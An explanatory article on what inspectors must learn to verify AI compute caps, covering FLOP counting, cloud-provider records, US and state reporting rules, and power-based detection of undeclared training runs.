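# The minimum set of facts a compute cap requires inspectors to learn

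## What a compute cap limits and which facts decide whether it is kept

A compute cap limits how many arithmetic operations a company or state may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or for some other stated kind of AI work. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. That many chips fill buildings, while data and algorithms take up very little room, which is one reason people who want to regulate the most capable models often propose limiting computation.

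A compute cap needs an inspector, which may be a government agency, an international body or a device that both sides trust. The operator is the company or state whose chips the inspector checks. Some of the relevant facts are quantity-level, meaning they are only counts and categories: how many chips ran and for how long, how many operations they performed, how large the model is, and whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one. Content-level access goes further, to the code, the training data, the model itself, or what users typed into it and got back.

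The difference matters because the same chips hold other people's secrets. Cloud customers may process medical records on them, states may process classified intelligence, and AI companies keep their most valuable property there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize power. Power could be centralized even if nothing leaked, because a body able to read everyone's computation would know what each company and government was working on and could use that knowledge for purposes unrelated to the cap. States have also historically been unwilling to accept inspection methods that leak security secrets, so a regime that lets inspectors learn too much may never come into force.

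### Training, operations and chips

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. The model's size is the number of weights it has. Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the software measures the error. The software then calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error and makes those changes, a step called the gradient update. Training repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens. Inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs, has no gradient update, so the weights don't change.

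Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A chip's peak rate is the FLOP/s it would reach if it never had to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Real programs do have to wait, and the share of the peak that a computation achieves is its utilization. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, and cloud companies usually bill in this unit.

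### Two ways to count the same run

An inspector can count the operations in a training run from the model's side or from the machine's side. From the model's side the usual approximation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of the cycle just described. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out the changes to the weights costs about twice as much, which adds four more operations. From the machine's side the count is:

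training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilization

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses this version for audits of cloud companies, with a default value for utilization where nobody has measured it.

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient test because Meta published both figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times their product is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total that Meta reports.

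For the machine-side estimate, Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, which reproduces Meta's fact sheet for the model, gives 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* gives the same figure. (Both pages also list 39.3 million hours, which is the total for three models.) NVIDIA lists the H100's peak rate as 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format. Multiplying the hours by 3,600 seconds and by the peak rate gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. This is an upper bound, nearly three times the true figure, because it assumes the chips always ran at their peak rate. Meta reports a utilization of 38% to 43%, and at 41% the estimate falls to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

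The two counts still differ by almost a fifth, for two reasons. Meta's chips spent a little under a tenth of the elapsed time on restarts and other interruptions, which the chip-hours presumably include. The factor of 6 also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another. NVIDIA's more detailed count for this model comes to about 6.5 operations per parameter per token, or 4.1 × 10^25 for the whole run. With both corrections, the two counts agree closely. Such differences wouldn't matter for a run at half the cap, but they decide whether a run near the limit complies, so a cap has to specify the counting method as well as the number.

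The cap also has to specify whether repeated work counts. Training software often recomputes an intermediate result because fetching the stored copy from memory would take longer. Baker and colleagues therefore separate model FLOP, which count each operation once, from hardware FLOP, which include the repeats. The 6-times formula gives model FLOP, while a meter attached to a chip would tend to register hardware FLOP.

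### When chip-hours are enough

Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and the inspector knows only that Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours. The upper bound of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is above the cap, so chip-hours alone cannot show that the run complied, although it used well under half of what the cap would allow. The inspector would also need to know that utilization was no higher than 91%, but not its exact value. Baker and colleagues describe about 50% as common in training, so a ceiling that both parties accept in advance might be enough without any measurement. However, engineers keep improving utilization, and an operator who exceeded the assumed ceiling without disclosing it would gain operations that nobody had counted.

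Running 10,000 H100s for 100 days uses 24 million chip-hours, which at the 16-bit peak rate could deliver at most 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The run is under the cap whatever the operator did with the chips, so the inspector does not need to learn the utilization, the size of the model, or whether there was a model at all.

This conclusion depends on the number format. Chips can store each number in fewer bits, which loses some precision but speeds up the arithmetic. In an 8-bit format, the H100's peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice the 16-bit figure. The bound for the same 10,000 chips then rises to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so chip-hours alone no longer show that the run stayed under the cap.

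| Run | H100-hours | Upper bound, 16-bit | Upper bound, 8-bit | Utilization needed to pass 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 91% in 16-bit, 46% in 8-bit |
| 10,000 H100s for 100 days | 24 million | 8.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Impossible in 16-bit, 58% in 8-bit |

An inspector can either learn the number format, which is a small detail of the training recipe and reveals little, or assume the faster format every time. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, assuming the faster format lets the inspector clear any run below about 14 million H100-hours without further questions. If the inspector knows that the operator used only 16-bit operations, that threshold rises to about 28 million. Each additional fact the operator discloses widens the range of runs that need no closer inspection. A cap written simply in FLOP counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations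 equally, but lawmakers could choose to weight them differently.

### Caps on total operations, on speed and on size

So far the cap has been a limit on total FLOP, but a cap can limit other quantities, and the choice changes what the inspector must know. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which name thresholds. The limits on total compute above which they forbid training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the proposals also limit speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s, which are roughly the peak 16-bit rates of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

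A cap on total FLOP limits accumulated computation, so the inspector needs a history of it. Meta trained Llama 3 in two stages, pre-training on a large body of text and post-training to make the model follow instructions, and the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP figure covers only pre-training. If the cap applies to a model, somebody has to establish which runs contributed to it. Otherwise, an operator could train for a while, stop, and present the continuation as a new, smaller project. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. A cap must also specify whether producing synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for training another, counts as training or inference, since it is inference done for training (the EU's AI Act has its own rules on what counts toward the total). Chip-hours cannot show which runs belong together, so the inspector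 needs some record of which weights were derived from which. This record can consist of labels and dates and need not include the weights.

To check a cap on FLOP/s, an inspector needs to know the number of chips, their type and their peak rate, but not what they computed. Baker and colleagues use "compute cap" only for a limit on the combined power of the chips an actor owns, and they say that checking one takes declarations of ownership and a search for hidden chips, but no facts about use. Of the available rules, this one requires operators to reveal the least, but it restricts chips that serve customers as much as chips that train models. A patient operator can also still accumulate a large amount of computation. Chips with a combined peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, at 40% utilization, would pass 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. The cap does slow operators down, however. One of the proposals pairs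 a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s with a total of 10^27 FLOP, which an operator who kept to that speed would need more than three years of perfect utilization to reach.

A cap on model size would depend only on the parameter count, which the operator knows exactly. None of the thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten list is a size cap, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that tabulates the compute behind a range of open models, suggests a reason. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 13 billion of them. Its training on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters but took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A size cap set between the two would catch Trinity Large, the model that used less compute. Under a cap on total FLOP, an inspector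 would need to put the number of active parameters per token into the formula, since using Trinity Large's full 400 billion would overstate its training compute by a factor of about thirty.

### Declared and undeclared use

This arithmetic works only if the inspector has the right inputs for every run. Baker and colleagues divide verification along the same lines. The inspector must confirm that an operator's declared uses of AI chips are as described and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses.

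For each declared run, the inspector has to check whether the operator described it truthfully and whether the run as described breaks the rule. Under a compute cap the second check is easy, because the inspector only compares a count with a limit. Verifying the count takes more effort, but the inspector has a specific run to examine. The operator can produce records, and trusted chips can rerun random segments of the training to check whether they give the claimed results.

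An undeclared run gives inspectors nothing to examine, so they have to show that no such run took place on either declared or undeclared chips.

On known chips, the method is what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors add up the chip-hours that the declared work should have needed and check whether many are left over. For Llama, at 41% utilization, NVIDIA's more detailed operation count accounts for about 28.3 million of the 30.84 million H100-hours. The remaining 2.5 million fit the interruptions that Meta reports, and there is no reason to suspect anything else. But at the same utilization, 2.5 million H100-hours could also perform about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is negligible under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a run nearly four times the limit could be hidden in what looks like ordinary downtime. A low cap therefore requires finer records, with interruptions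 logged hour by hour, while totals could be enough for a high cap.

Undeclared chips are harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as caps come down. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest is probably traceable, but that would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Searching for the buildings works only for large sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may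 be able to find smaller sites. They also do not rule out that an operator who took trouble to hide could conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

The lower the cap, the easier it is to break in secret. Hidden H100s working at 40% utilization would need almost ten months to pass 10^26 FLOP if there were 10,000 of them, and satellites would have a fair chance of finding the building. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 of the same chips would pass it in one month, in a building that looks like any other.

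A training run can be spread over many small sites. For such runs, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends financial and procurement intelligence, such as audits of organizations suspected of undisclosed purchases. It also favors physical inspections, because discovering one site can expose the whole operation. The useful facts here are sales records, chip locations and electricity bills. Even reading all the code at declared sites would not reveal chips hidden elsewhere, so a lack of evidence about undeclared sites is a poor reason for more intrusive inspections at declared ones.

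A violation can also fall into more than one category. An operator might do half of a forbidden run on known chips and half on hidden ones, keeping each half too small for either check to detect. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin for this, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

### What the operator declares, what a device senses and what the inspector learns

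A well-designed inspection system can separate what the operator declares, what the instruments measure and what the inspector learns, though arguments about intrusive inspection often conflate the three. With an electricity meter, for example, the operator declares a training run, the meter measures power, and the inspector learns an upper limit on the work done, without any of these steps revealing the content of the computation. Power limits the work because every operation uses energy, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes. Whether measurements can also distinguish training from inference is a separate problem.

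Other designs give the device far more information than the inspector receives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of control mechanisms built into or around chips, describes a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure between an AI chip and the outside world. It monitors every instruction and data transfer, so it can count operations without counting any twice. The survey also covers proposals for chips that stop after a set number of FLOP. In such a scheme, the device has complete content-level access, while the inspector could learn only a single total, or only that the chip is still running.

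Baker and colleagues take the same approach to declarations. Theirs would include the weights, training data and code, because a checker needs these to confirm that a run happened as described. But the material would go into a sealed system that outputs only the result of an agreed test, which at the strictest is a yes or a no. That single bit reveals almost nothing. A few kilobytes would be far too little to leak a full set of weights, which runs to terabytes, but could be enough to leak an algorithm.

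Under a compute cap, then, the inspector need not learn anything beyond quantities, even where a machine must read everything to confirm them. The operator will still worry about the machine itself, which might contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage, and will want to take it apart before installing it. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides vet, but they count the security of such hardware among the unsolved problems.

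People would still have to see the content in two cases. The first is when an agreement forbids certain lines of AI research. For such agreements, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that operators submit the code for training on monitored chips, so that inspectors can look for new techniques. It also proposes a review of training data where the agreement restricts the data. Counting operations could not replace these checks, because a forbidden method may use no more computation than a permitted one. The second case is when inconsistent counts raise suspicion. Baker and colleagues would have the inspector first request clarification and conduct a focused investigation, then let more of the test results out of the sealed system. Reading the operator's code directly comes near the end of that sequence, and they note that it would break the confidentiality that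 the rest of their design protects.

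## What cloud providers already know about their customers' computation

Cloud companies already have much of the information about compute use that a compute cap depends on, because they need it to bill their customers and keep their machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use this information, and that records providers mostly hold already can establish what type of work a customer did, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it took. Neither finding requires reading the customer's code or data.

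A "compute provider" here is any company that runs large numbers of AI chips, including one like Meta that mostly serves itself. The provider would do the first round of checking and keep the detailed records. Its reports to the government could be limited to cases where it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, though regulators might require routine reports on the largest training runs. Most customers would never be reported, since very few rent enough chips to train a leading model.

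### The records

Heim and colleagues drew on providers' privacy policies and on six interviews with cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024. The table lists the main records they found. A server here is a single computer that holds several AI chips.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and internet addresses | Who opened the account | Who controls the customer, if the details are false |
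| Type and number of chips | The highest speed the customer could reach | Whether the chips were busy |
| Hours of use | With the chip count, the most operations the customer could have performed | How many it did perform, and on how many separate jobs |
| Data entering and leaving the site | Whether computers elsewhere may have taken part | What the data contained |
| Power draw | Roughly how hard the chips worked | The exact count, because power does not rise in proportion to performance |
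| Network traffic between servers | Which machines worked on the same job, and whether the pattern resembles training | Which model the job produced |
| Use of each chip's processing cores and memory | Utilization, and whether it was steady or variable | What the work was for |
| Operation counters for each number format | A nearly direct count of operations | Whether the operations served one model or several |

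The chip count and the hours are the hardest of these for customers to falsify, because the provider allocates the chips and records the hours. Customers can more easily give a false name. They can also change their power and traffic patterns by running a program in an unusual way, but this usually wastes compute, which may deter them when a run costs tens of millions of dollars.

Cloud providers routinely have data on billing, power and network traffic. Only some track how busy each chip's cores are, which is difficult when a customer rents a bare machine and installs all the software. Operation counters would give the most precise count of operations, but providers are least likely to have them because tracking them for an individual customer would be unusual. Heim and colleagues think the terms of service would have to spell out such tracking. They add that very detailed readings might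 expose something about the customer's data, even if nobody looks at the data itself.

Providers normally cannot inspect the code, training data or settings of a run, so they cannot confirm, for example, which dataset a customer used. A cap on operations doesn't depend on knowing the dataset.

### From an invoice to an upper bound

Heim and colleagues roughly estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to perform 10^26 operations. An invoice for that rental would show about 130 million chip-hours. At the chip's 16-bit peak rate, those hours could yield at most 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Because that maximum is above a cap of 10^26, an inspector could not confirm from the invoice alone that the customer had stayed under the cap.

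Heim and colleagues describe two ways to get closer to the true figure: a theoretical estimate, which assumes a utilization, and an empirical one, which uses readings from the chips. At 34% utilization the total comes to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. (Their guide is a generous one, as about 38,000 chips would have been enough.)

Even this better estimate is a total for the customer, not for any one model. If the customer trained three models of equal size, each took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and none exceeded the cap. The customer might also have used the chips to run a chatbot for those 90 days. Network records can narrow this down, because servers that never exchanged data probably did not train the same model. Still, a high total only gives the provider a reason to check what the chips were used for.

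### From a usage pattern to "probably training"

A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. Training at that scale keeps the chips busy at a fairly constant level, whereas the load from inference typically varies. During the run, the servers exchange data in regular patterns that depend on how the engineers divided the model among the chips, and little data passes between the cluster and the internet.

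Heim and colleagues suggest that providers first ask large customers to declare what they are doing, then check the declaration automatically against these patterns. The check could use simple thresholds or a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort work into types. If the result is unclear, the provider would investigate further.

One classifier reached 95% accuracy at telling apart AI jobs built on ten kinds of model, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and real customers' work would be more varied. A 5% error rate might also be far too high if each error meant reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

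More recent tests have produced better figures. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings that NVIDIA chips provide as standard, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, though it was less accurate on some training that they had deliberately disguised. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. That rate is tolerable if a flag leads to a question to the customer, but not if it leads straight to a penalty. Their largest test machines had eight chips, so the result does not show how well the method would work on a cluster of 60,000.

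A low-precision number format is weak evidence that a workload is inference rather than training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models in 8-bit formats, although people sometimes assume that training needs more precision than inference does. The most direct evidence of training would be the weights changing in memory, but Heim and colleagues say providers cannot currently observe this.

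They also expect the patterns to shift as algorithms and hardware change, so a classifier would need regular updates. They are confident mainly about classifying pre-training and large-scale inference. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model generates answers and then learns from their scores, which mixes inference and training on the same cluster. A cap that counts reinforcement learning would therefore have to rely on the provider's records where they are least clear.

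### The US reporting rules of 2023

Heim and colleagues used Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, as their case study. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls the order the first working example of a compute threshold. The order's thresholds determined who had to report, but did not cap anything.

According to the Federal Register (2023), the reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Their developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. A cluster counted as large if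 it was in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second.

The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies. If a foreign customer used their chips for a training run above 10^26 operations, the companies would have to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, sources of payment, contact details and the IP addresses they used to log in. Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules, which help detect money laundering. The department published a proposal in January 2024.

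The government would have learned less about computation from these reports than one might expect from the order's thresholds. The text doesn't list total training compute among the things developers had to report, although Heim and colleagues describe the order as requiring it. Filing a report implied only that the model was above the threshold. The order also didn't say how anyone would check a developer's statements. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to identify large domestic customers as well, so that the government could compare the companies' records with American developers' reports.

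The rule for foreign customers had another gap. It applied only if the run both exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the speed threshold. The 60,000 H100s in the earlier example could far exceed 10^26 operations in 90 days, but their combined peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, which is below the threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic their peak is 1.2 × 10^20, which is above it. The order did not specify a number format.

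President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, soon after taking office.

### What the law asks for in late 2026

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). This makes the count more definite than usual. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. But the figure only determines which developers the law covers. Those developers must publish a report with a new model that lists such things as its release date, languages and intended uses, and the largest companies must add summaries of their risk assessments, but the report does not have to include a compute figure.

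New York's RAISE Act has the same definition and will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to file a statement with their names, addresses, major owners and contacts. It also lets the new state office responsible for the law require other information in the statement, so the office could ask for compute figures without a new law.

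*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government early access to certain models. Whether a model qualifies depends on a classified test of its hacking abilities, not on its training compute.

Neither state law nor the June order requires a developer to state how much compute it used, so what the public learns depends largely on what companies choose to disclose. California may move toward outside checks. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered. Cloud records would be an obvious way to check.

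### When the provider is not independent

A cloud invoice is good evidence partly because two companies with opposing interests have accepted it. The customer would dispute a charge for chips it never used, and the provider wants payment for every chip it supplied. This protection disappears when a company trains models in its own data centers, as Google does. It may also be weaker when the customer and provider have close financial ties, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their cloud providers in 2024.

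Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both sides profit from rapid progress in AI. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, licensing providers, limiting the closest partnerships and, if necessary, carrying out direct inspections. These measures would help a government supervise companies within its borders. An inspector could also compare a provider's records with chip sales.

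An international cap raises a harder problem, because the provider and the developer may both answer to the government that wants to break it. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law requires companies to help with intelligence work, and that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to hand over access to at least 42,000 accounts. They give these as reasons foreign customers might distrust a reporting scheme. But a state with such powers could presumably also order a provider to falsify its records, and foreign inspectors would be unlikely to notice from the records alone. Similarly, Rahman and Tajdari say their method, which uses chip readings, works on a site the suspected party controls only if the hardware prevents that party from altering or replacing the readings. Sensors outside the chips are another possibility.

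### Splitting a run among providers

Honest providers can also miss a violation if each sees only part of it. A similar trick in banking is called structuring, where a criminal divides a large payment into several small ones to avoid an automatic report.

Suppose the customer divides the 60,000-chip run among five providers, each supplying 12,000 H100s for 90 days. Each provider could calculate from its invoice that the customer used at most 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Every provider would clear the customer, even though the whole run comes to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Using measured utilization would make the count more accurate, which helps honest customers, but it would also make splitting easier. Two providers would then be enough, since each would count only about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

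The customer could also use all 60,000 chips at one provider for 18 days, then move the half-trained model to the next. The chip-hours on each invoice would be the same. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate speed as well as total operations, because a customer computing that fast deserves attention even if it leaves early. Splitting the work among providers at the same time keeps the speed at each one low, but the sites then have to exchange data during training. Providers meter the data that enters and leaves.

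Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold would discourage developers from splitting their computation among providers. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each. Few companies can supply that much computing power. The argument holds for a developer who wants to exceed the limit tenfold, but it is much weaker for one who wants to exceed it by half.

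Several accounts at one provider can serve the same purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that a single actor may be coordinating all of a provider's customers. The provider then has to add up the compute of any customers it cannot show to be independent. Knowing who ultimately owns each customer becomes as important as knowing how many chips it rents. Heim and colleagues propose that providers check ownership as thoroughly as banks check their riskiest clients, and share information with one another through a system that protects trade secrets.

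Such a system would need to record each large customer's true owner, chip-hours, dates and rate of use, and probable type of work, but not its code or training data. Even so, the system's operator could see which companies were training large models and when, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would very much like to know.

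## Electrical measurements that show whether a model is being trained

When an operator owns its data centers and keeps its own records, the inspector needs other evidence, and electrical measurements could provide it. Four studies from 2026 test whether power, current and similar readings can show that chips are training a model, without anyone reading code or data. Ideally the inspector would learn only whether gradient updates took place.

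### The trace that training leaves

Each training cycle has a forward pass that makes predictions, a backward pass that works out the changes to the weights, and an optimizer update that writes the new weights to memory. Inference has only the forward pass.

A chip's power draw changes during each training cycle. It is high during the forward and backward passes, which consist mostly of arithmetic. During the optimizer update the chip mostly waits for its memory, so its current dips briefly and then recovers when the next cycle starts. Training also uses more energy than inference on the same text, about three times as much by Rahman and Tajdari's estimate, because the backward pass requires extra arithmetic.

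Power draw shows a second rhythm when many chips train one model together. The chips all compute, pause to exchange results, then compute again. Because they do this at the same time, the rises and falls add up, and a meter outside the building might detect them.

### Recognizing training on a single chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, an NVIDIA data-center chip. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, so it needs no connection to the chip's software. They recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second. Of these, 680 came from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each performing inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle.

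Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier first detects whether the chip is doing AI work, then whether that work is training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for labeling every trace "training". Most of the useful information was in fairly slow changes in the current. When they kept only one reading in 256, accuracy fell to about 95%.

They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after showing it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the dip during the optimizer update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

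Rahman and Tajdari, who relied on the chip's own sensors, tested a wider range of work. Their collection has 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 others, although a table in the paper lists 16 others. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate across the whole collection and at least 99% accurate on chip models it had not learned from. Accuracy fell to an average of 92% on unfamiliar kinds of disguise, and to between 43% and 87% on the hardest ones, which they designed knowing how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

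An inspector who uses their own probe doesn't have to rely on the chip's own readings, which the operator could alter. But the inspector needs physical access to the machines, and Gargiulo and Kulp think this probably requires a continuous presence on site.

High accuracy in one laboratory may not carry over to another. A chatbot reads the user's prompt and then generates a reply, but Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings cover only the reading. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two of their classifiers on new recordings from the same model of chip. One classified all the prompt reading as training. The other did so only 2.4% of the time, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Differences in the recording equipment may explain part of this, but inspectors would face such differences too.

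### Looking for undeclared work

Kimpson's own method learns what the permitted work looks like and flags anything else, rather than trying to recognize training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had suggested this approach. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model. The detector learned only from recordings of the declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling.

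The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Kimpson then ran it continuously, set to raise an alarm whenever it flagged three of five successive windows. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

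An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged runs that calculated training updates but discarded all of them. The current therefore shows that a chip calculated updates, which is strong evidence of training but doesn't prove that any model changed.

The method also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. With a recording from only one session, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of the text generation on other days. If the recordings leave out a permitted workload, the detector may raise constant alarms, which at least reveals the mistake. It is worse if the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording, because the detector then treats training as normal and raises no alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and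 regularly test the detector with known training that resembles permitted work as closely as hidden training might. A company that serves many models would need many more recordings, and Kimpson did not test how quickly that burden grows.

### One meter for a whole data center

Probes on every chip would be expensive and intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead studies a single meter on the power supply of a whole facility. Companies keep such data from real facilities confidential, so all the paper's detection results come from simulated power traces.

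In the simulation, power draw falls by about 30% each time the chips stop computing to exchange results, roughly once a second. The time between drops varies because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so the detector tracks these changes. Over five minutes, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two power readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

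The most effective disguise tested hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows. The detector still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day by combining evidence from many windows. In a small training experiment, the same disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

These figures depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training part follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real traces. The detector also searched only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, take ten seconds as a reasonable estimate for one training step of a very large model, so inspectors might have to widen the search. Large batches of inference and the power controls inside a chip can also produce a regular rhythm like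 that of training.

### False alarms on 100,000 chips

Kimpson's one false alarm in 8.8 hours came from monitoring a single chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or roughly 270,000 a day. For the whole site to average one a day, each chip could average only one about every 274 years.

The true rate could be higher or lower, because a single alarm is very little data. The alarm came while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The chip generated text for only 28 minutes without an alarm, and Kimpson calculates that such a short test cannot rule out a rate of 6.3 false alarms an hour. On 100,000 busy chips, that would be 630,000 an hour.

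Inspectors would therefore have to respond only when many chips are in alarm at once, since a large training run occupies many chips simultaneously. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 30 of the 100,000 chips would be in false alarm at any moment. A rule that ignored anything below 500 simultaneous alarms would filter these out but still catch a run on 1,000 H100s, which could pass 10^24 FLOP in a month.

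This calculation assumes that false alarms on different chips are unrelated, which may be too optimistic. Kimpson's detector wrongly flagged text generation only in the first seconds of a job, so if thousands of chips started the same job together, they might all set off false alarms. The rule also misses small runs. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that a small fraction of all AI compute could fall within the margin of error of such sensors.

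Waiting longer before raising an alarm also helps, since large training runs last for weeks. If every five-minute reading could trigger an alarm, a 1% error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at the facility meter. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined evidence from successive readings and raised an alarm only when that evidence was strong enough. This produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large hidden training run. However, the result comes from the same simulation, and at a real site an unusual workload that lasted for weeks could mislead the test repeatedly.

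Software could also compare each remaining alarm with the operator's job schedule before a person looks at it. Most alarms might have an ordinary explanation, such as an undeclared maintenance program.

### From a yes or no to an amount

Reliably detecting whether a chip is training would be almost enough to verify an agreement that permits only inference on monitored chips. Most compute caps allow some training, so inspectors also have to know how much took place. Kimpson and colleagues note that their facility meter would detect permitted training as well and cannot measure the size of a run.

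Power readings are less useful for measuring how much computation is taking place than for showing whether a model is being trained. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* concludes that power readings alone put only a loose limit on the amount of hidden computation, though they become more useful when inspectors can combine them with other information.

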